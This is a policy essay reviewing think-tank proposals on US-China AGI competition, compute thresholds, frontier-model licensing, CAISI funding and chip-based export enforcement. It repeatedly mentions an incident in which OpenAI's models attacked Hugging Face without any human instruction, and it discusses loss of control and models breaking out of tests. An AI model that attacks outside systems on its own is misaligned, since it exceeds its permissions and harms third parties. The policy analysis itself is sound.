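Many people in Silicon Valley describe the prize in the race as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stokes defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and works out what the United States and China might then do. He calls this "informed speculation" and does not forecast whether or when AGI will come.

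Stokes is not sure that China is in the same AI race as the United States. He examines Chinese policy through four "lenses" and finds a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never. Transformer reports similar doubts and blames the idea of a race for distorting the debate about AI rules in both countries. If these doubts are justified, some American haste is a response to a competitor with a different goal.

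Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive;
- new military capabilities;
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale;
- the political effects that follow.

None of these makes the first country to build AGI dominant by default. It would have to use AGI for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. If an AI engineer cost $200 an hour to run and a human engineer cost $100, a country would gain little by replacing the human with the AI, however capable the AI was. The first country to build AGI may also be the first to lose control of it, which could even leave that country worse off.

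Stokes then divides the future into four phases, each with its own choices. While both states are still pursuing AGI, their position is close to the two-state example above. The next phase, when one state is close to developing AGI, looks more dangerous. The other may see a last chance to prevent a lasting disadvantage through sabotage or force, much as a government in a nuclear crisis may be tempted to strike before it is too late. Stokes wants US officials to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, though Chinese officials can run the same exercise about the United States.

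In the third phase only one state has AGI. If that state is China, Stokes wants the United States to be ready to reverse-engineer the technology or steal it. But Withers, Kim and Chiu warned in *Off Target*, also from CNAS, that a buyer who has only a finished model may be unable to find a fault that arose in training. The United States would have the same problem with a stolen model, and less time to deal with it. In the last phase both states have AGI, and the danger comes from what the two rivals do with it rather than from one side's monopoly.

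Stokes says the phases may blur because AGI could arrive gradually or out of sight. A government that cannot tell which phase it is in might attack a rival that was years from success, or relax when the rival was nearly there. His proposal to track the inputs to AGI, and when models reach important levels of performance, may therefore be the most useful on his list, and it would help whether AGI came soon or never.

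His other proposals would stop American resources and technology, including chips, from helping Chinese AI, but would also open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The prospects for such channels improved when the two presidents discussed AI in May 2026. Stokes regards the tension between competition and cooperation as permanent, and wants policymakers to manage it without settling for either unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation. That is sensible, but it leaves officials with the hard part, which is deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

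### Should officials plan for AGI at all?

Other authors whose work CNAS carries disagree about whether AGI is a useful idea. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praises the White House for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan. On this view, AGI has no clear definition and no bearing on the main policy questions, and talk of its arrival mostly brings AI companies more users, data and revenue. The article also argues that the country lacks a careful, evidence-based plan for using the AI it has.

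Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty in *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025). He writes that because nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it, governments should take precautions against the worst outcomes now. He describes how a system that could rewrite its own algorithms might improve faster and faster, and surpass human abilities before anyone noticed. He also observes that the hope of a permanent advantage has already led some people to call for an AGI "Manhattan Project" and others to call for military attacks to stop a rival's project.

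The complaint that AGI is poorly defined is reasonable. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term's meaning has shifted since it left the technical literature, and a law or treaty that took effect "when AGI arrives" would start an argument about whether it had. But a vague term doesn't show that the danger is small. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face whether or not they counted as AGI. Officials can plan for specific abilities without using the term, such as whether a model can break out of a test or help to train a better successor.

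The disagreement affects the race because it concerns how much the winner gains. If there is a threshold beyond which the leader wins for good, almost any risk can look worth taking to get there first. Coming second matters much less if AI improves step by step and its benefits depend on how well a country uses it. Stokes leans towards this less dramatic view, though a government that fully believed it would have little need for plans to steal the technology.

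### Can the United States lead and stay safe?

Drexel wants the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China to avoid a race to the bottom. He expects little cooperation from Beijing, and fears that if the two powers are nearly equal, each will lower its standards to keep up. He acknowledges that people who work on AI safety fear such a contest, but argues that it has already begun and that nobody has a better feasible option. Egan, Spencer Michaels and Withers also support American leadership in their 2025 CNAS report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, but they treat managing AI's risks as a way to keep it.

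There is sound logic in this, but the two-state example shows its limits. Suppose the United States is so far ahead that it has a 90 per cent chance of winning with caution and 95 per cent if it rushes. With the prize and the harm from an accident each set at 10, rushing raises its expected gain by 0.5 and its expected loss by 1, so it has reason to be careful. China may still rush. If rushing would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 25 per cent, its expected gain rises by 1.5, which outweighs the same expected loss of 1. The American lead has then removed half of the added accident risk, and the other half remains in China, which Drexel trusts less.

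A lead also has to be long enough to be useful. A company that is six months ahead can spend at most six months on extra testing before it loses its lead. Companies decide how long to test, and they compete with others in their own country as well as with China. An American laboratory that is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival but two weeks ahead of another American one has only two weeks to spare, and beating China would not give it more time.

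Rivals can also shorten a lead. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of CNAS write that Chinese developers have extracted capabilities from American models through unauthorised access, a practice called adversarial distillation. Drexel's favourite comparison is little reassurance that a lead would last, since he notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived.

"Lead and stay safe" is therefore coherent only if the leader will at some point give up some of its lead for safety. In September 2026 some of the leading companies said they would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the pace of improvement in their models' capabilities. The historian Ferguson reports in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) that Amodei also wants outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and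 coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. OpenAI's leaders and others made commitments too, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. Ferguson took the sudden agreement as a bad sign. But the policy needs shared standards like these, because they stop American companies from using up the lead to beat each other.

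Drexel's 2025 recommendations have no such step. He wants more computing power, data and talent, and a vision of American AI for the rest of the world that dwells less on risks, partly because developing countries suspect that talk of extinction is a way to hold them back. He would continue to promote safety norms, but more discreetly. Nowhere in the list does he say how large a lead would be enough, or what the United States should do differently once it had one. Without that, "lead and stay safe" tends to become "lead". His own ratings also leave more room for diplomacy than his conclusion does. Of the four areas he studied, he rated catastrophic risk the most promising for cooperation with China, at "medium-low". (Drexel has since moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, where he still presents the AI race as a moral contest as well as a military one, as in *Three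 Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026).)

Remler, who works on AI policy at CNAS, argues in his report *Red Lines* that China's advanced models threaten US security whatever America's relative advantage, and that policymakers should measure that risk in absolute terms rather than by who leads the race. This fits the example above, in which an accident hurts both states no matter who is ahead. The lead may still be valuable, but it does not by itself make the US safe.

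In the CSIS paper, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen question how much is at stake in the rivalry with China. They set out a strategy of "restraint", under which a gap with China matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. They do not consider China's pursuit of AI an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence already protects the homeland. A government that agreed would have less reason to rush. But Lonergan and Jensen also favour lighter regulation at home to help AI companies grow, so a calmer view of China would not by itself make companies more careful.

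National security professionals seem to lean towards caution. The September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 100 of them about their priorities. They would not make general-purpose, highly autonomous AI the top priority, and they wanted to balance speed and safety with more weight on safety. Most respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. They disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered.

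These answers weaken the claim that the people who know the military threat best all want to go faster. They are less evidence of what the same people would do in office. In the two-state example, both governments prefer mutual caution, worth 5 points to each, to a mutual rush, worth 3, but they still rush when an accident means a loss of 10 points. A harder question is how much slower a respondent would want the United States to go if China did not slow down at all.

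In their foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, advise AI companies to build the capacity to test whether a loss of control would be visible in time, instead of putting everything into the capability race. Scharre had given the Pentagon similar advice in 2021, because the United States can improve testing without waiting for China to agree.

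## How would CNAS authors regulate the most capable models?

In 2023 several CNAS authors suggested that companies might need a government licence for the most capable AI models, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine. By late 2025 CNAS authors were instead asking the government to get better at testing these models and responding to accidents, and to keep compulsory rules in reserve. Both approaches need a way to decide which models to cover, and the usual criterion has been the amount of compute used in training.

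### The licensing proposals of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case for licences. Two of its 24 authors, Markus Anderljung and Tim Fist, had CNAS affiliations, and Anderljung also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not every author necessarily agreed with the whole paper.

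They gave three reasons for acting before a model causes harm. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, users may get around its safeguards, and copies can spread fast. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

The authors describe two kinds of licence. A company would need a deployment licence to release a frontier model widely, and might also need a development licence to build one. To get a development licence, it might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and had assessed the risks before training began.

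During and after training, the company would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as designing a biological or chemical weapon. An ability would count as dangerous only if it added significantly to what people could already do without the model. The company would also test whether the model reliably did what its developer and users intended. Outside experts would examine the model too. The results would determine whether the company could release the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. A regulator could later revoke the licence.

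Deployment licences resemble drug approval. Development licences are rarer, but the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. The Hugging Face incident strengthens the case for development licences, because the main model involved was never meant for release. Anderljung and his co-authors had already noted that even before release, companies often use models internally and thieves can steal them.

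The CNAS authors thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate. Before introducing it, the government would need better tests, expert staff and protection against capture by the industry, such as a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated.

Two weeks later, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) were more direct in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence" Request for Information*. They asked Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI with the power to enforce minimum standards. They also wanted the government to track the data centres that could train such models, set cybersecurity standards for them and make them check the identity of customers who used large amounts of computing. In the meantime, they said, the government could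 require good safety practices from any AI or cloud company that wanted a federal contract.

### Which models would count?

Nobody can reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities before training it, but developers know roughly how much compute they plan to use, so Fist and his co-authors suggested a threshold in FLOP (computing operations). In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4. The order did not require companies to get the government's permission.

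Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, asked how such a threshold would hold up over time. He started from GPT-4, whose final training run in 2022 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $50 million. The compute used to train the largest models had been doubling every 7 months. Better chips doubled the computing power a dollar could buy every 2.1 years, and the rest of the growth came from spending, which doubled every 9.7 months.

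Algorithms were also improving, with efficiency doubling every 8.4 months. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, therefore doubled about every 3.8 months. On these trends, a frontier model in 2024 would use about 11 times as much compute as GPT-4 and algorithms about 7 times as efficient, giving it about 80 times the effective compute.

Such growth cannot last, because by 2033 a single training run would cost $600 billion. Scharre therefore made a second projection, in which spending grows more slowly and chips stop improving around 2031.

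| Year | Cost of final training run (2022 dollars) | Training compute relative to GPT-4 | Effective compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $220 million | 9 times | 60 times |
| 2027 | $1.2 billion | 100 times | 20,000 times |
| 2030 | $4.3 billion | 900 times | 3 million times |
| 2036 | $30 billion | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

Scharre argues that private companies could afford a model with a million times GPT-4's effective compute by about 2030 without any scientific breakthrough. He calls the slowdown in spending arbitrary, says that none of this is a prediction, and does not claim to know what such a model could do. But because such models may be affordable that soon, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, he thinks governments should write rules early for systems much more powerful than GPT-4.

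### How soon would a capability fall below the threshold?

Better algorithms also mean that later developers can match an old model with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the compute needed at the start. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the halving time *h* is 8 months. After three years, or 4.5 halvings, the same capability needs 10²⁶ × 2^(−4.5), or about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could then reproduce the model with less than a twentieth of the compute that once triggered the reporting rule.

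Scharre used the measured rate of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. The formula also shows how long a capability that first needed 10²⁷ FLOP would stay above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Halving time | Compute needed after three years for a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for a 10²⁷ FLOP capability to fall to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 9.0 × 10²³ | 18 months |
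| 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 28 months |
| 13 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 43 months |

A threshold might need revision after a year and a half or might last more than three years, and that uncertainty matters to a legislator. Leading companies have also started to withhold details of their best models, which could slow the spread of new methods.

Costs fall even faster, because chips improve along with algorithms. Scharre estimated that a 10²⁶ FLOP model would cost $155 million to train in 2024, and that matching it would cost about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028.

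He describes three things a government could do with its threshold. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP prove dangerous, it could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so that the same capability stays covered. If they prove harmless, it could raise the threshold and watch only the newest models. Or it could leave the threshold alone, which would gradually bring more developers under the rule but slow the spread of later, more powerful capabilities. The choice depends on what 10²⁶ FLOP models can do, which nobody knew in early 2024. The Biden administration had picked the number because no publicly known model had reached it, not because of any known hazard.

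Better algorithms also limit what a government can achieve by restricting chips. Scharre estimated that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips would pay about ten times as much as its rivals for the same training run. Algorithmic progress would make up that difference in about 28 months, which fits his conclusion that such developers would be two to three years behind. He therefore wanted to combine chip restrictions with rules on models, including export controls on some trained models. Otherwise, a restricted developer could download a model published by someone else. In a later article, *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), he returned to chip controls, which governments might also use to enforce rules on training.

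### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Some dangerous systems need little compute. In 2022 researchers made an AI tool for finding medicines look for poisons instead. It proposed more than 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and his co-authors left narrow tools like this out of their definition of frontier AI and said that separate rules should cover them. That is reasonable, but it means a compute threshold addresses only part of the danger.

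The more recent objection concerns general-purpose models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that events have undermined an assumption behind nearly every major AI regulation, that progress comes mainly from ever-larger runs of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, adds that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

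Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters. It needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model reasons for a million tokens before answering, it uses about a thousand times as many. The extra reasoning may let it solve problems it couldn't solve before, but it doesn't change the model's training compute, so a model below the threshold remains below it.

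Scharre acknowledged in 2024 that better prompting, step-by-step reasoning and linking models together could improve a model after training. He defended the compute threshold only as a way for regulators to choose which models to examine while their abilities are still unknown. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), Sexton similarly calls training compute a workable proxy as long as definitions keep changing and account for capabilities.

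This defence works for light duties such as reporting, where a threshold that covers a harmless model only makes the developer file an unnecessary report. It works less well for a licence, where the same mistake could delay a useful product, and it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Fist and his co-authors accepted that any technical threshold would have such flaws, and they also wanted each model to be tested, including with the tools that users might connect to it.

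A regulator could also license the company instead of the model, an option that Anderljung and his co-authors mention in a footnote. A large training run would bring a developer under rules that could cover everything it did afterwards, including how long it let its models reason. This would address much of the run-time problem for the leading companies, but not for a small company that took a published model and ran it with enormous amounts of computing power.

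### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* draws on the history of radio spectrum licences to argue that an AI licence would be a "golden ticket" for the companies that received one. The comparison is only partly fair, because spectrum is scarce (transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other), while a government could license every AI developer that met its standards. As Lawfare points out, licensing systems could vary widely in the number and types of licence they offer.

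Licensing would favour large companies if the paperwork were expensive, even with no limit on the number of licences. Suppose compliance costs $10 million per model. That adds about 6 per cent to the cost of a $155 million training run, but a third to the cost of a $30 million run, which is what Scharre expected a 10²⁶ FLOP run to cost by 2029. A fixed threshold would therefore become harder on small companies over time, even if it affected only the largest companies at first. Anderljung and his co-authors suggest subsidies for smaller developers. CNAS helped to run workshops on the subject with CSET, whose *Regulating the AI Frontier* lists capture by "powerful incumbent companies" among the risks.

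*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay replying to the licensing proposal, makes a deeper objection. If AI does become powerful enough to threaten society, rules on who may develop it could give a few organisations overwhelming power over everyone else, and this might be impossible to undo. The objection applies to any rule that tries to make the models themselves safe, as opposed to rules on how people use them.

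One side fears a permanent concentration of power and the other fears the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy, and neither could be reversed. Scharre observed that rising costs were already pushing frontier research towards an oligopoly, so power might become concentrated even if the government did nothing. The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in rules on use. No human told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, so there was no malicious user to punish. Still, the essay identifies a real weakness in the licensing proposal, which deals much more with keeping dangerous models from the public than with controlling the companies that would have them.

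One compromise is to delay open release without banning it. Scharre counted 14 months before an open equivalent of GPT-3 appeared and seven for GPT-3.5. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought that growing costs and secrecy could lengthen the delay. A longer delay gives a government more time to study a new capability in a few companies' models before everyone can download models that have it.

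### From licences to preparedness

Withers had asked Congress for a regulator in 2023. Two years later he was a co-author of a very different set of proposals, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. They do not ask for licences or a new regulator. They want the federal government to see risks coming, change policy quickly and respond well when something goes wrong. Their nine recommendations include:

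- making CAISI the lead agency on AI risk, with a larger budget;
- legal protection for employees of AI companies who report dangers;
- a working group on AI and national security, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council, which would report to Congress every quarter at first;
- plans, written in advance, that set out which legal powers officials could use in an AI emergency;
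- exercises that bring together officials, AI companies and other organisations;
- a board to investigate serious AI incidents;
- talks on incident response with other countries, including China.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration saw heavy regulation as a threat to American leadership. Egan and her co-authors quote his call for rules that are "smart". Their precedent is aviation, where early airline leaders wanted federal safety rules because the public was afraid to fly. Apart from the politics, they are cautious because early rules have to rely on projections. In 2023 more than 1,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Egan and her co-authors think a pause would have deprived the country of major advances.

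The CNAS authors use the European Union as a warning about regulation. European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 per cent in 2024. This is weak evidence against the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in June 2024, after most of the decline. Older laws such as the EU's data protection rules may have contributed to the decline, and the authors concede that regulation alone does not determine who leads in technology.

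The investigation board, one of their more concrete ideas, would replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members completed only three major investigations and could not force companies to hand over information. The new board would have full-time members and subpoena power. After the Hugging Face incident, it could have stayed at OpenAI until it had answers, whereas the outside researchers had only six days.

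The retreat from licensing is only partial. Egan and her co-authors also want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. Under such a plan, developers could not deploy a model with dangerous abilities until they had shown that its safeguards were adequate. This requirement is close to the deployment licence of 2023, and the main difference is that it would take effect only after voluntary cooperation had failed.

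The authors never say what would count as failure, so officials could always decide to wait longer. Some of the authors' own examples could qualify as failures. Google had promised to report on its models' capabilities and on outside testing, but it published a brief safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the launch and a fuller evaluation more than a month after it. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

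Egan soon no longer wanted to wait to make incident reports mandatory. In their July 2026 article for CNAS, she and Ruby Scanlon pointed to a bill that would require these reports, the AI Incident Reporting Act. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced it on 25 June. Egan and Scanlon also wanted to add AI risks, including misalignment, to a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

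### CAISI's role and budget

All of this depends on having someone in government who can understand the results. CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily given it access before release. Both companies said it had helped them find ways users could bypass their models' safeguards. It also studies foreign models, and in September 2025 it found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were more expensive than leading American ones and more vulnerable to some attacks.

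CAISI gets about $10 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $88 million. Egan and her co-authors propose $59.2 million: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. Each employee would cost $342,000, based on a salary of $190,000 plus 80 per cent for benefits and overheads. The total is about 0.05 per cent of private American investment in AI in 2024.

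The larger budget would not solve the recruitment problem. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team, and even the proposed salary is below that range. CAISI would have to attract people who care about the work or want access to classified information. The authors also suggest borrowing experts from universities and federally funded research centres. The budget is still probably their safest recommendation, because the government would need these skills under any system of rules. Two other think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the America First Policy Institute, have also called for more money, and the proposals range from $59 million to $100 million a year.

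### What the law requires in December 2026

American developers don't need a federal licence to train or release a frontier model. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Biden's reporting rule was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. The rule ended when Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Federal oversight is now based on Executive Order 14409, which Scanlon and Egan want the White House to extend to internal models.

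A president could do little more without Congress. A full licensing system "would almost certainly require new legislation", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, although existing laws on defence production and exports could achieve parts of it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Its main powers lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them when Egan and her co-authors finished their report that November.

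California has gone further than the federal government. Its governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but signed SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, and the larger ones must publish a safety framework. They don't need the state's approval to release a model. Egan and her co-authors thought parts of the law were sensible but worried about a patchwork of state rules. They also opposed blocking state laws before a federal system was in place to replace them.

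The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would cover a model the size of GPT-4. The EU can raise or lower it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act does not require a licence either. Major American companies signed the EU's code of practice for such models in July 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter.

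Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three stronger proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the licensing idea of 2023, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

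The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a problem with a model that nobody planned to release. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute needed to reproduce a given capability halves every 8.4 months, the rate Scharre gives, it would fall by more than three-quarters in that time.

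## Can rules be enforced through the chips themselves?

Compute thresholds work only if developers report their training honestly, and export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad, work only if buyers keep the chips where they promised to. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers propose building part of the enforcement into the chips through "on-chip governance mechanisms". These could produce evidence of how an owner had used a chip and disable it if the owner broke the terms of sale.

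CNAS researchers thought export controls were a poor solution on their own. Controls have to be very broad to be effective, which costs American companies sales and encourages other countries to build supply chains that exclude those companies. Even then, officials struggle to track chips after they leave the United States. If chips could enforce rules themselves, the government could allow more sales while restricting particular users and uses.

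### What the parts do

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed to draw images on screens. The proposal would add a security module to every powerful accelerator for data centres. The module is a small, protected component that holds secret digital keys and can block the rest of the chip from operating. It would work with three other features.

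**Signed firmware.** Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The manufacturer adds a digital signature to each version, using a private key that nobody can sign without. If anyone changes the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the module blocks the chip. The module can also require the latest version, so that owners have to install security fixes.

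In **remote attestation**, the module signs a report on the chip's firmware and software with a key unique to that chip. Someone far away can then confirm which chip the report came from and that nobody has altered it. To support claims about training, a developer would run the work in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area of the chip. It could then prove how much computation it had used without revealing its data or model.

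An **operating licence** is a digital key that expires, much like a software subscription. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a new one at regular intervals, and the module blocks any chip without a valid key.

Signed firmware protects the program that checks the licence, attestation provides evidence for the issuer to decide whether to renew it, and the licence requirement lets the issuer restrict a chip by refusing renewal. Much of this technology is already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some multiplayer games use a security chip to stop cheating.

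### One chip from sale to shutdown

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys an AI chip on condition that it stays there, with an operating licence that lasts 90 days. Before shipping the chip, the manufacturer records its identity and its buyer. When the company installs the chip, the module checks the firmware and sends a signed report. The manufacturer matches the report to its records and sends back a key that works only on that chip and only for 90 days. The check and renewal repeat automatically, and the company's engineers barely notice.

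In the second year an inspector finds an empty slot where the chip should be, and the company cannot explain it. The manufacturer informs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, and refuses the next renewal request. The chip keeps working until its current key expires, and then the module blocks it.

The length of the licence is a compromise between disabling stolen chips quickly and keeping honest customers' chips running. Under a 90-day licence, a chip stolen at a random moment would work for another 45 days on average. A one-day licence would cut that to half a day, but if the manufacturer's licensing computers failed, every honest customer could lose the use of its chips within a day. If one renewal in 1,000 failed by mistake, 100,000 chips on 90-day licences would be wrongly refused about 400 times a year, so someone would have to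 investigate each refusal before the chip shut down.

### Which uses need the most security?

Aarne, Fist and Withers consider export enforcement the most promising early use of these features. Later, the same features could verify claims about training, such as how much computation a developer used or which data. No chip could do this alone. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 7.8 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a 10²⁶ FLOP training run of that length would need about 13,000 of them at full speed. A verifier would have to add up the records of all these chips and know that there were no others, so Aarne, Fist and Withers also want a way to track who owns data centre chips.

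The third use is to check compliance with international agreements. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think such chips would have their most distinctive advantages here. In their design, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, a dedicated processor produces verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do.

The protection a chip needs depends on its owner. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The table gives illustrative examples.

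| Owner | Example | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative | A cloud company in an allied country | Existing features, strengthened by firmware updates |
| Covertly hostile | A developer that would understate its training if nobody could tell | Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections |
| Openly hostile | The buyer of a smuggled chip, or a state that has abandoned an agreement | Tamper-proof hardware |

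Tamper-evident hardware keeps a permanent trace of any interference, which is useful only if an inspector will see it, while tamper-proof hardware has to withstand the interference.

Export enforcement is the most promising early use, and it can involve all three kinds of owner. A licensed buyer with a reputation to protect may need little monitoring, but American inspectors won't be checking a chip that has been smuggled into China. The hardest cases therefore depend on the least developed protection. The paper accounts for this by proposing the first licences as an extra precaution on exports that the government already plans to allow to places with a high risk of smuggling.

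### How long would it take, and why would chipmakers help?

*Secure, Governable Chips* estimated that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take about four more years to become widespread. If the work had begun in January 2024, the security would have been ready between mid-2025 and early 2028, and widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. Older chips without it would remain in use.

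They wanted the White House to set up a working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards agency. They also proposed a public prize for finding security flaws in existing chips. Because a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, only a few governments would have to agree.

To motivate the chipmakers, the Commerce Department would offer "advance export market commitments", an idea borrowed from government guarantees to vaccine developers. If a company built certain security features, the department might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to stop refusing nearly all exports to lower-risk customers in China. This would cost no public money, but it works only while the government is holding back sales that the companies want. If the government later allowed those sales without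 conditions, the companies would lose this incentive to build the features.

That December, CNAS (2024) released a follow-up working paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri that again proposed security features in hardware. They added that buyers can evade controls through shell companies, which makes checking the chip more useful than checking the paperwork.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

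Location verification is simpler than an operating licence and does not require any power to switch a chip off. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

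A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is roughly 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, since a 30-millisecond reply might come from Hainan or from a busy network in Malaysia. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

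CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, though not always Malaysia from Singapore. Location verification would also let honest owners prove that they still had their chips, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. But it does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet, which is a matter for separate Commerce Department rules on remote access.

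### Is it a backdoor?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that adding them would be a gift to hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly opposes compulsory location checks because it expects them to create new weaknesses in systems that use American chips, including allies' systems.

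A backdoor usually means a secret way around a system's security. Aarne, Fist and Withers reject backdoors and secret monitoring, and buyers would know about the features they propose. Much of the danger would remain even without secrecy. An honest owner could lose the use of a data centre if someone stole the keys used to issue operating licences, or if Washington withheld renewals during a trade dispute. Aarne, Fist and Withers tell American officials that these mechanisms, once installed, would allow "rapid and flexible responses to new developments and threats". A foreign buyer could fairly read this as a warning that the terms might change after the sale.

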